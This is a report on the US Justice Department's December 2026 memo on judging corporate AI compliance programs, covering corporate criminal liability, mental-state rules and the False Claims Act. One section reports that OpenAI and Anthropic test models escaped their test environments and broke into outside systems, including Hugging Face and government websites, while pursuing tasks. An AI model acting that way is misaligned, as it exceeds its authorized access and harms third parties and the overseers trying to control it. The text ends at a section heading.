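# The US Justice Department's December 2026 guidance on corporate use of AI

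## What the Justice Department issued and the background to it

On 3 December 2026 Todd Blanche, the US Attorney General, sent federal prosecutors a memorandum on how to judge the compliance programs of companies that develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence. A compliance program is the policies, staff, controls and checks a company uses to try to prevent and detect lawbreaking in its own business. Prosecutors investigating a company look at its program before deciding what to do with the case, and the memo gives them principles and sample questions for cases that involve AI. It calls the technology "Super Intelligence", or SI, which is now the US government's official term.

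The memo is nine pages long (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Blanche addressed it to all component heads and US attorneys (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). Components are the department's divisions and agencies, such as the Criminal Division and the Antitrust Division, and US attorneys are the chief federal prosecutors in the country's judicial districts. Together these officials handle practically every federal criminal case against a company.

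The guidance "creates no new legal obligations", according to its cover page, which Smalley quotes, and it requires no particular technology, testing method, recordkeeping procedure or compliance structure. The department also declines the role of a "general regulator" of AI, which means roughly that it will act when someone has broken a law and will not write rules for the industry in advance. Blanche presents the guidance as an application of "long-standing, pre-existing legal obligations and prosecutorial considerations". The department's Super Intelligence Task Force, which helped to issue the guidance, may revise it as the technology and the facts of cases change.

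When the Department of Justice (2026) announced the guidance, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said it was meant to encourage companies to adopt AI safely and "to provide predictability" about how the department will assess them. Stephen Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general, said the department hopes to find firms that "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". Agents here are AI systems that take actions, such as sending messages or placing orders, with little or no human input at each step.

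Ignoring the memo is not itself illegal. The memo matters because prosecutors have a great deal of discretion in how they treat a company under suspicion, and the quality of its compliance program is one factor they consider.

### How federal prosecutors deal with companies

American law allows the government to charge a company with a crime, alongside or instead of the people who work there. *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, a chapter of the Justice Department's internal rulebook, the Justice Manual, guides prosecutors in making that choice. The chapter applies to partnerships, sole proprietorships and unincorporated associations as well as corporations, so a "company" here can be very small. It contains no presumption for or against an indictment. Prosecutors have, in its words, "substantial latitude in determining when, whom, how, and even whether to prosecute".

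That latitude produces a range of outcomes. The harshest is a criminal charge, which leads to a trial or a guilty plea and, if the government succeeds, to a conviction. The mildest is a declination, a decision not to bring charges. Two kinds of negotiated agreement lie between them:

- Under a **deferred prosecution agreement**, prosecutors file a charge in court but hold off pursuing it for a fixed period. If the company keeps its promises during that time, the government drops the charge.
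- Under a **non-prosecution agreement**, prosecutors file no charge so long as the company keeps its promises.

The promises usually include paying a penalty, cooperating with investigators and repairing the compliance program. Some companies must also accept an independent compliance monitor, an outsider who checks on the repairs and reports to the government. Either kind of agreement should contain a statement of the facts of the crime and the department's reasons for settling, and the department normally publishes the agreement.

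The difference between these outcomes can matter more to a company than the fine. A convicted company may lose government contracts or licenses, which partly harms shareholders, pensioners and employees who did nothing wrong. The Justice Manual tells prosecutors to consider such harm, and it treats the two kinds of agreement as a "middle ground" for cases where neither a conviction nor a declination seems right.

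Declinations, or decisions not to prosecute, have become more prominent in 2026. In March the department adopted a single corporate enforcement policy, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) described as a move toward consistency. Until then, divisions and individual US attorneys' offices had written their own policies on companies that report themselves, and the Southern District of New York had announced a new one only shortly before. The firm believes the single policy reinforces the department's push for companies to report misconduct before prosecutors find it. Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy* reports that Campus Eye Management, an optometry practice in New Jersey, became the first healthcare company to obtain a declination under the new policy.

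To choose among the outcomes, prosecutors start with the questions they would ask about any defendant, such as whether the evidence is sufficient and whether they would probably win at trial. For companies, the Justice Manual adds eleven factors. Several concern how serious the wrongdoing was, how far it had spread through the company, and whether the company had a record of misconduct. Others concern whether the company disclosed the matter voluntarily, cooperated, and fixed the problem. Prosecutors also consider harm to bystanders, the interests of victims, whether civil or regulatory remedies would be enough, and whether charging the responsible individuals would be enough. The remaining factor, fifth on the list, is the "adequacy and effectiveness" of the compliance program.

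Prosecutors judge the program both at the time of the offense and when they decide whether to charge. A company with weak controls at the time of the offense can therefore improve its position by fixing them before that decision, though the earlier weakness still counts. The list of factors is illustrative, and in most cases no single factor is decisive, but an offense can be serious enough to warrant prosecution whatever the other ten factors suggest.

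### What the memo adds to: section 9-28.800 and the ECCP

The memo supplements two existing texts on compliance programs. Section 9-28.800 of the Justice Manual, in the chapter on business organizations, covers the fifth factor. The Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs (ECCP), a Criminal Division reference document, turns that section's general instruction into questions a prosecutor can ask a company.

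Both are organized around three questions: whether the program is well designed, whether it has adequate resources and enough authority inside the company to function, and whether it works in practice. The answers affect the decision to charge. They also affect the form of any enforcement action, the size of any monetary penalty and the compliance duties that a settlement imposes, according to the law firm Shearman & Sterling in *A Stark Warning from the DOJ to Consider AI Risks*.

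Suppose a bank employee helps a customer launder money. A prosecutor working from the ECCP would ask whether the bank had identified money laundering as a risk in that line of business, which is the most its written policies could show. The prosecutor would also ask whether the staff assigned to watch for it had the time and authority to stop a transaction, and whether their alerts led to anything.

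The Criminal Division published the first ECCP in 2017 and has revised it several times. The fifth version, published on 23 September 2024, replaced one from March 2023 and was the first to cover AI, according to *Key Insights from DOJ's September 2024 Update*, a law firm's note to its clients (Jestin, Bitkower and colleagues, 2024). The department had been preparing the change for most of that year. In February 2024 Merrick Garland, then Attorney General, named the department's first chief AI officer, and his deputy, Lisa Monaco, announced "Justice AI", a series of meetings with people from civil society, universities, science and industry about the technology's risks. According to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, the Criminal Division used the initiative to ask corporate compliance executives how to update the ECCP. A directive to add AI risk to the document followed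 in March.

The resulting questions cover both the AI a company uses to do business and the AI it uses to police itself. Prosecutors ask whether the company has assessed the risks of its technology and taken appropriate steps against them. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* (2024) singled out questions about how far humans are involved. Haynes Boone's *Best Practices for Addressing the DOJ's Expectations for AI Risk Management* reproduces several more:

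- How does the company monitor and enforce accountability for its use of AI?
- How does it train employees to use the technology?
- Does it monitor and test its AI to see whether the system works as intended and in line with the company's code of conduct?
- How quickly can it detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values?

Much of what federal prosecutors may ask about AI in December 2026 is more than two years old and comes from a different administration. These four questions would suit a lender whose software scores loan applications for staff to review. They fit less well when an AI agent negotiates with a supplier overnight and places the order before anyone has reviewed it. The memo covers such cases in more depth, directing prosecutors to what the company allowed a system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether anyone can later establish what happened.

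The list of addressees also matters because the ECCP belongs to the Criminal Division, which no longer has all the prosecutors who used to work from it. In 2026 the department created a separate Fraud Division, its first significant new component since 2006, under a rule that took effect on 24 August. In April, while still acting Attorney General, Blanche had ordered the transfer of more than 150 Criminal Division prosecutors to the new division (Day, Feagles and Vrestona, 2026, *What DOJ Fraud Division Rule Resolves And What It Doesn't*). A memo to every component reaches those prosecutors wherever they now work. It also reaches US attorneys' offices directly, with the Attorney General's authority.

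None of these texts gives a company much basis for a challenge in court. The Justice Manual's chapter is internal guidance, and its opening section states that nobody may rely on it to create enforceable rights. A company that thinks a prosecutor has misjudged its program can argue the point with the prosecutor and the prosecutor's superiors. The predictability that Woodward promised therefore depends mostly on prosecutors applying the guidance consistently.

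### What the government means by "Super Intelligence"

The memo uses "Super Intelligence" in a much wider sense than "superintelligence" has in AI research, where it usually means a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. The government's term comes from Executive Order 14434, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to Robinson, the order directs federal agencies, as far as the law permits, to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications where they would previously have written "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI".

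A footnote in the memo defines the new term, SI, by reference to the technologies and systems that the statutory definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) already covered, together with their "rapidly advancing capabilities". Congress enacted that definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which organizes federal work on AI. The definition is broad because it was not needed to identify which corporate software prosecutors should examine. It describes a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans have set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

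Plenty of unremarkable software fits:

- **A spam filter.** Its objective is to keep junk out of an inbox. It predicts whether each message is junk, and the prediction determines where the message goes.
- **A bank's card-fraud system.** It estimates how likely a purchase is to be fraudulent and may refuse the payment while the customer is standing at the till.
- **Recruitment software that ranks applicants.** It recommends whom a manager should interview, which affects who gets the job.

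None of the three requires a chatbot or a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced AI systems at the time. Robinson also reads the definition as broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools.

The definition does exclude some software, though the boundary is unclear. Under its second sentence, AI systems take in information about an environment, turn it into models through automated analysis, and use those models to produce options for information or action. A payroll program that multiplies hours by an hourly wage does none of this and presumably falls outside the definition. A purchasing system that approves every order under $500 is harder to classify. It makes decisions that affect the world, which satisfies the first sentence, but a programmer wrote the rule by hand and the system builds no model, so lawyers could argue either side.

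Uncertainty about borderline cases will matter little to most companies, because almost any firm of moderate size uses something the memo clearly covers. A hospital that buys software to suggest billing codes is covered just as clearly as the laboratory that trained the underlying model. The memo refers to "risk-based" programs, in which a company puts its attention and money where the danger of lawbreaking is greatest. A spam filter poses little such danger, so prosecutors will not necessarily expect the hospital to guard it as closely as its billing.

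### From the Accord to the memo

In September 2026, the month of the renaming order, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact on controls and audits. As Smalley summarizes it, the Accord calls for rigorous internal controls so that companies can make sure their technology operates as planned, detect problems quickly and fix them. The Accord does not legally bind other companies, but Blanche's memo cites it and, in Robinson's account, calls it informative, so it has some bearing on how prosecutors look at companies that did not sign.

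The Justice Department set up its own body, the SI Task Force, in early November. The task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and serves as its main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Weiss co-chairs the task force. The civil mandate matters because the government can sue a company without bringing a criminal charge, for instance to recover money lost to false claims on public programs.

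The task force's early publicity implied a rather different focus. Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, quoted its job as ensuring that the technology is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", which suggests fraudsters and foreign hackers. Four weeks later the task force helped issue guidance for any business that uses AI in its operations. The two aims are compatible. In a statement on the guidance, Blanche referred to "new ways in which criminal conduct can occur", and some of these involve legitimate companies whose AI systems do something unlawful or whose employees use the systems to break the law.

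Politics probably also played a part. Smalley notes that the guidance arrived while the public and some Republican lawmakers were criticizing the Trump administration's hands-off approach to regulating AI. A memo on enforcing existing law lets the administration show that it takes misuse seriously without proposing new rules. Smalley's own view is that the department wanted to remind the industry of its existing obligations.

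### The memo's principles

The body of the memo sets out six principles. The first five, in Robinson's account, deal with liability, controls, delegation and records:

1. **Liability.** Using AI does not change the elements of an offense, and unexpected behavior by a system does not by itself create criminal liability.
2. **Controls and guilt.** Weak controls do not necessarily prove a crime, and misconduct does not by itself prove that a program was ineffective.
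3. **The three questions.** Prosecutors ask of AI controls what they ask of any compliance program: whether the design is good, the resources and authority adequate, and the results real.
4. **Delegation.** Prosecutors examine what the company permitted an AI system to do, who had responsibility for oversight, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks.
5. **Records.** Prosecutors evaluate whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of what both its people and its AI systems did.

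## When a company is criminally liable for what its AI does

Under the memo's first principle, the elements of an offense, which are the facts prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt, are the same whether or not a company used AI. They nearly always include an act, such as submitting a false bill, and usually a mental state, meaning what a person must have known or intended for the act to be that crime. Surprising behavior by an AI system is therefore not enough to establish guilt, but handing a task to AI does not shield the company or its people either. Guilt depends on whether "responsible personnel", in Robinson's summary, took part in the crime with the required mental state.

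Suppose a hospital buys AI software that reads patients' records and suggests billing codes, which determine how much Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, will pay. The software starts suggesting codes for more expensive treatment than the patients received. Health care fraud is a crime only if someone acts knowingly and willfully. If nobody at the hospital has noticed, the hospital may owe money back, but nobody has committed fraud. If the billing manager notices and tells the staff to keep sending the bills because revenue is up, the manager is as guilty as someone who typed the false codes themselves.

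Federal law has long covered people who commit crimes through someone or something else. Under 18 U.S.C. 2(b), a person who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if they performed it themselves is punishable as if they had done so. A typical example is a manager who gives an honest clerk false figures to submit. The same rule presumably covers a manager who tells an AI agent to send fraudulent invoices.

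Cases are harder when nobody at the company wanted the crime to happen, or when it is unclear what anybody knew. These cases depend on the general rules American courts use to decide whether a company is guilty of a crime.

### How an employee's crime becomes the company's

A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute to it the acts and mental states of the people who work for it. This doctrine, called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), comes from the civil law of accidents and other private wrongs. In a federal criminal case, prosecutors generally have to show that an employee or other representative committed the crime, did so within the scope of the job, and meant at least partly to benefit the company. They do not have to convict the employee as well.

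The Supreme Court approved this in *New York Central v. United States* (1909). A railroad's managers had violated a federal statute by arranging secret rebates for companies shipping sugar to Detroit. The railroad argued that convicting it would in effect punish its shareholders, who had done nothing wrong. The Court disagreed, partly because corporations handled so much of the country's business that exempting them would leave the government without an effective way to control abuses. The ruling could have been limited to the rebate statute, which itself attributed employees' acts to the company, but lower federal courts have applied the doctrine to federal crimes generally, including ones that require intent.

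Under the doctrine, a company can be convicted of a crime that it told its employee not to commit. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that had not contributed to a local association for attracting conventions. Hotel managers had told the agent not to take part in any such boycott, but a federal appeals court still upheld the company's antitrust conviction. Even a good compliance program is therefore not in itself a defense to a charge based on an employee's crime, which is one reason companies care so much about prosecutors' discretion.

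Now suppose Hilton had given the purchasing job to an AI agent, with the same instruction, and the system had made the same threat. The word "agent" is misleading here, because in law an agent is ordinarily a person who acts on someone else's behalf. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, classifies computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The software cannot commit a crime as an employee can, so there would be no crime to attribute to the company unless prosecutors found a human at the hotel who intended the threat, or at least knew about it and let it go ahead.

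### Knowledge and willful blindness

Prosecutors seldom have direct evidence of what someone was thinking, so they usually ask jurors to infer it from messages, approvals, warnings and what the person did next. In the hospital case, the key document might be an email in which an analyst tells the billing manager that use of the most expensive billing codes has doubled since the new software arrived, although the patients are much the same. The manager looks innocent after suspending the software, but not after keeping it running for another six months and asking the analyst to stop putting such things in writing.

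The manager might also try not to find out. The memo allows for this by treating willful blindness as a sufficient mental state where the offense accepts it. The Supreme Court's leading definition comes from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for conflicting patents without mentioning that it had copied SEB's product. The Court held that a defendant is willfully blind, and can be treated as having knowledge, if two conditions hold:

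- The defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists.
- The defendant takes deliberate action to avoid learning of it.

*Global-Tech* was a civil case, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law, and federal courts now use the test in prosecutions too.

Both conditions exclude people who were merely careless. A negligent manager should have realized that the bills might be false but did not. A reckless manager realized there was a serious risk and went ahead. Neither is willfully blind on those facts alone. A manager probably is willfully blind if they read a warning from the software's vendor, conclude that the hospital is probably overbilling, and cancel an audit to avoid seeing the result.

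If a manager suspects a problem and does nothing, that failure to investigate is not obviously a "deliberate action", although a jury might consider it one if the manager would normally have investigated. This situation will probably be common with AI. A human clerk who is overbilling may confess, complain or be caught by a colleague, but software can go on producing false billing codes until somebody arranges to check them.

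### Adding up what several employees knew

Knowledge inside a company may also be scattered. The hospital's analyst might know that the billing codes have changed, a nurse might know that the patients received simpler treatment, and someone in purchasing might know that the vendor adjusted the software to raise revenue. None of them would know that the hospital is sending Medicare false bills, though a person with all three facts would probably work it out. Courts disagree on whether the hospital itself "knows" in such a case.

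The main authority for treating a company as knowing everything its employees collectively know is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several checks, each for less than the threshold, and the bank filed no reports at the time. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. The federal appeals court in Boston approved that instruction, reasoning that companies divide up duties and information and should not escape liability by doing so.

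That decision is a weaker precedent than it appears. The offense also required willfulness, and for that the court relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties, not just on the combined knowledge of innocent employees. Some individual employees also knew a good deal. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the use of collective knowledge to prove the mental state required in a False Claims Act case. The court was concerned that combining scattered facts can turn a company's failure to communicate internally into something like guilty knowledge.

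AI will probably make this dispute harder to avoid, because the people who build a system, buy it, test it and use its output may work in different departments or different companies. A company's monitoring software might instead collect all the relevant facts on one screen that nobody reads. It is unclear whether criminal law would then treat the company as knowing those facts, since no employee knows them.

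### Weak controls and the Bank Secrecy Act exception

Part of the memo's second principle distinguishes a bad compliance program from a crime. Prosecutors can find a company's controls deficient without "necessarily establishing mental state or other elements of an offense under most statutes", in the wording Robinson quotes.

This follows from the rules on mental state. If the hospital never tested its billing software, it was careless, which is not enough for health care fraud. But the word "necessarily" matters, because the same gap in the controls can be evidence of guilt once prosecutors know how it came about. If the manager canceled an audit after reading the vendor's warning, that may be the deliberate action that *Global-Tech* requires, whereas if nobody ever thought to schedule one, that suggests a poor program.

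The phrase "most statutes" allows for a few exceptions, and a footnote in the memo gives the Bank Secrecy Act as an example. The Act is the main US law against money laundering, and it requires banks to have a compliance program. *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), from the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), concerns Bank of America and lists the main parts of such a program: internal policies and controls, independent testing, a person responsible for day-to-day compliance, staff training, and checks on customers. Because the program is compulsory, a bank can violate the Act by running a bad one, even if nobody proves that a particular employee helped a money launderer.

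Bank of America admitted the violations in the order. The Treasury announced on 13 October that the bank would pay more than $1.21 billion for breaking money-laundering and sanctions law (Smoak, 2026, *Bank of America Pays Record-Breaking Penalty of $1.2B*). Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* treats the deal as a warning to banks about supervising the technology that monitors their customers' transactions.

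FinCEN's case was civil. A criminal conviction under the Act requires willfulness, so even here prosecutors must prove more than weak controls. Such cases can still end in conviction. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate program, among other offenses. If a bank lets AI screen transactions and barely supervises it, that neglect may itself be the prohibited act, whereas a hospital's neglect of its billing software is at most evidence about some other act.

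### Civil liability for reckless disregard

In another footnote, the memo says the department has tools beyond criminal law and cites the part of the False Claims Act that governs civil lawsuits. The Act, which covers false claims for government money, lets the government recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf for a share of the proceeds.

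The government can prove a case under the False Claims Act much more easily than it can prove criminal fraud. It needs to show only that its version of events is more likely than not. The Act also defines "knowing" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of whether a claim is true, and it requires no specific intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the defendant's own beliefs matter. A company meets the recklessness standard if it is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that its claims are false and submits them anyway.

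For the hospital, the rules on mental state work out roughly as follows.

| What the billing manager did | Mental state | Criminal health care fraud | False Claims Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had no reason to suspect the software | Innocent mistake | No | No, though the hospital may owe repayment |
| Should have seen the risk but never thought about it | Negligence | No | Probably not |
| Saw a serious risk of false bills and sent them anyway | Recklessness | Usually not | Yes |
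| Thought the bills were probably false and canceled the audit to avoid finding out | Willful blindness | Probably | Yes |
| Knew the bills were false and kept sending them | Knowledge | Yes | Yes |

The second row is not fully settled, because the Court in *SuperValu* left open whether a company can be reckless for missing a risk so obvious that it should have known about it. The answer matters to companies that install AI without thinking much about its errors.

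The Act matters most to hospitals, defense contractors, universities and others that receive federal money. It is of little use when an AI system harms a private company, as happened in the best-known incidents of 2026.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic intrusions

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had got out of their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking abilities with some of their safeguards reduced, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's note to clients (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). The models carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days with little or no human direction. They were looking for information they needed to complete a task, according to the Associated Press article *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal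 accountability* (Tucker, 2026).

Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it detected the intrusion, the legal news site Above the Law reports. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until well after the threat was under control and the FBI had been told, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. It found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations, two of which had not noticed, and it blamed a misconfiguration. Anthropic reported a fourth case in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*) and said in October that its agents had meddled with government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*). OpenAI's agents had also accessed some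 data from US government websites, according to CBS News (2026, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*).

A human who knowingly did what these models did would be committing a crime, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) observes. The relevant statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Four of its offenses could matter here:

- intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information
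- knowingly accessing a computer without authorization, with intent to defraud
- knowingly transmitting code or commands and thereby intentionally causing damage
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage

Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent under the Act when an AI system carries out the intrusion. They think the offense of recklessly causing damage gives prosecutors a plausible theory. A company that switches off safeguards, tells a very capable model to look for security weaknesses and leaves it some connection to the outside world is arguably disregarding a known risk.

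This theory has a serious weakness because the defendant must have accessed the computer *intentionally*, even if they caused the damage "recklessly". Running a dangerous test carelessly is not the same as meaning to enter Hugging Face's network. The Act also defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so copying information without altering or blocking anything may not count.

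The precedents Cohen and colleagues cite do not fully match the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, because the defendants in those cases meant to access the machines involved. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a graduate student who designed a self-copying program to get into other people's computers. It spread across university, government and military machines and did far more damage than he intended. The case supports the idea that a person can be responsible for software that runs without further instructions. *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, concerned a software update that a carmaker deliberately sent to its customers' vehicles and that allegedly damaged them. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic meant their models to enter the victims' systems.

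Authorization seems simpler, since Hugging Face had obviously not given the models permission to enter. It can be difficult in other cases. In June 2026 a federal appeals court heard argument in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which concerns an AI agent that shops on Amazon with the customer's permission but against Amazon's wishes. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) describes it as an important case to follow, though it was still at the preliminary injunction stage.

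The relevant mental state could be that of anyone who designed the tests, approved the reduced safeguards or received warnings while the models were running. Prosecutors would need to show that at least one of these people intended the outside access or, perhaps, learned of it and deliberately let it continue. OpenAI's reported failure to notice the intrusion would therefore help its defense, because people cannot intend to continue something they do not know about. The same failure would count against the company in an assessment of its controls, which the memo's second principle separates from the question of guilt.

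Later events make it harder to plead ignorance. In September OpenAI paused training for a second time after another escape, which showed that its security upgrades since July had been insufficient (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). California has since sued the company, and alleges that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack (YAC News, 2026, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*). If that is true, and the same few people saw most of the warnings, a jury might doubt that the July attack surprised them. If different teams each saw one or two, prosecutors would face the dispute over collective knowledge. Willful blindness would require something closer to believing that a given model was probably inside somebody else's network, and even a manager who expected another escape might not have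 believed that.

Tucker reports that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, drew a comparison with a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison is useful, but it mostly supports a civil case. Private law has traditionally made keepers of wild animals pay for the harm the animals do, even if the keepers were careful, but it has not usually treated the animal's attack as the keeper's own act.

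No federal criminal charge against OpenAI or Anthropic over the intrusions is publicly known as of early December 2026. Federal prosecutors do have a reason to investigate, because Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the hacking statute against people who use AI to gain illegal access to computers. The order can give these cases higher priority, but it cannot change what the statute requires prosecutors to prove.

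The states have been more visibly active. In early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena. *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (MLex, 2026) describes an inquiry into whether the company's safety controls broke the state's consumer protection laws. Those laws may suit the facts better than the hacking statute does, because the state can focus on OpenAI's safeguards without proving that anyone meant to break into Hugging Face.

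### Harm with no guilty human

The intrusions illustrate a common objection to Blanche's approach. If criminal liability always depends on a human's state of mind, an AI system can do something that would send a person to prison without anyone being guilty. A company might reduce its risk of criminal liability by automating the work most likely to lead to crime.

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has developed this objection in several papers. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis argues that the rules on corporate liability fit software badly because they date from a time when only humans could act for a company. The results can be odd. In the Hilton case, a company was guilty because a human purchasing agent disobeyed instructions, but the company might well have been innocent if an AI agent had ignored the same instructions.

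Diamantis proposes that courts treat some algorithms as employees for liability purposes. An algorithm would qualify if the company exercises substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm's conduct as it would be for an employee's. This would use rules that courts already know and remove the legal advantage of replacing an employee with an algorithm.

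It would be hard to apply, however. Many companies rent AI from a provider, so a hospital might benefit from a billing system while the vendor controls most of how it works. Treating software as an employee also would not help a jury decide whether it "knew" that a bill was false. In an earlier paper, *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Diamantis suggests that the law could treat some algorithms as part of the company's own mind, much as some philosophers regard a notebook that a forgetful person relies on as part of that person's memory. The idea is not absurd, since jurors already infer human intentions from behavior. But a model may produce the same behavior for reasons very unlike a person's, and it is far from clear that criminal blame should depend on how closely its behavior resembles a person's.

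Another possibility is to punish the AI itself. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, focuses on cases where nobody can trace an AI system's harmful conduct to a culpable person. It rejects punishing the AI because that would require radical legal changes and could have significant drawbacks. Abbott and Sarch do see arguments in favor: the law already convicts companies, which have no minds either, and a conviction could express condemnation and put pressure on developers. But they prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability if necessary.

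There are decent replies to the objection even under existing law. One is that some crimes do not require intent or knowledge. Negligently discharging pollutants can be a federal crime under the Clean Water Act. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. If using AI does not change the elements of an offense, these laws also apply to automated factories and warehouses. A chemical company could be guilty if its staff carelessly let an AI system open the wrong valve and cause a spill, even if nobody intended it.

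Victims and governments can also sue, and for many harms that may be enough. A criminal conviction is supposed to mean that someone deserved blame. If courts convicted companies for unexpected harms that reasonable care would not have prevented, convictions would start to reflect bad luck more than blame, and shareholders and employees who had no part in the harm would often pay the fine. Critics already make this complaint about respondeat superior, and extending the doctrine to every AI system a company controls would strengthen their case.

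These replies only partly close the gap. They work well for pollution, unsafe food and false bills to the government, but less well for hacking, where the main offenses require intentional access or an intent to cause damage. A private suit under the hacking statute is of limited help, because the victim must show a violation of the same statute. Victims can also sue for ordinary negligence, but those claims depend on state law and may not cover every kind of loss. The objection seems right about a fairly specific set of cases, in which the statute requires intent, the company was careless, and no individual knew enough to be guilty.

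Prosecutors cannot fix that with a memo, since only a legislature can create a crime. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system capable of serious cyber harm should be an offense, mainly under British law. American lawmakers and experts are debating similar questions, including new federal legislation, according to Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026).

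Negligence would be a risky standard for such an offense. Anthropic learned of its first three cases by searching its own records, and two of the victims knew nothing until then. A company that could be prosecuted for any escape caused by carelessness would have less reason to search, and much less reason to publish what it found. Recklessness would be safer because it requires awareness of the risk, but prosecutors would again have to prove who at the company had seen the warnings and how they interpreted them.

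## How prosecutors judge a compliance program and what the judgment changes

If the hospital's billing manager knowingly sent Medicare the AI software's false codes, prosecutors could charge the hospital too. Before they decide, they will examine what the hospital had done to prevent and detect this kind of crime.

The memo's third principle applies the usual three questions about a compliance program's design, resources and results to AI. Most of the detail still comes from the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), or ECCP. Its sample questions are "neither a checklist nor a formula", and prosecutors should adapt them to the company's size and business. A clinic with 20 employees can have a less formal program than a national hospital chain, even if both use the same billing software.

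### Whether the program is well designed

Prosecutors start with the company's assessment of its risks. A well-designed compliance program concentrates on the kinds of lawbreaking most likely in the company's line of business. For a hospital that bills Medicare, false claims should be near the top of the list. Under the ECCP, prosecutors also ask how the company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, and whether it handles those risks as part of its general risk management. It would be a bad sign if a hospital left them entirely to its IT department. Prosecutors also look for controls against deliberate or reckless misuse by insiders and controls that keep a system to its intended purpose.

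One of the 2024 questions is "What baseline of human decision-making is used to assess AI?" To answer it, the hospital would need to know how often experienced human coders make mistakes. If they overcharge on 2% of records and the software overcharges on 6%, the hospital has a problem it could not detect from a vendor's claim of 94% accuracy. Many companies probably can't answer the question, because they never measured the error rate of the people whose work the software took over.

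The hospital bought its software, so a prosecutor would also turn to the ECCP's questions about outside suppliers: why the company chose this one, whether the contract describes the work, and whether the company has a right to audit the supplier and has ever used it. These questions mainly reflect concern about consultants and distributors who pass on bribes, but they suit AI vendors fairly well. If the vendor adjusted the software to raise revenue, a hospital that had no right to learn of the change is in a weak position, and one that had the right but never used it may be in a worse one.

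Under the memo, companies should also be prepared to explain what tools they use to track and reduce AI risks and what they have authorized their AI systems to do, according to Smalley.

A sensible program design may become outdated within a year. Prosecutors ask whether a risk assessment is a "snapshot" or draws on continuing access to data. This matters for AI because a vendor may update a model several times between annual reviews. Prosecutors also ask whether the company learns from problems at other companies in its industry. After what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, an AI developer that tests its models' hacking abilities in 2027 will find it hard to argue that a model's escape was unforeseeable.

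### Whether it has the resources and authority to function

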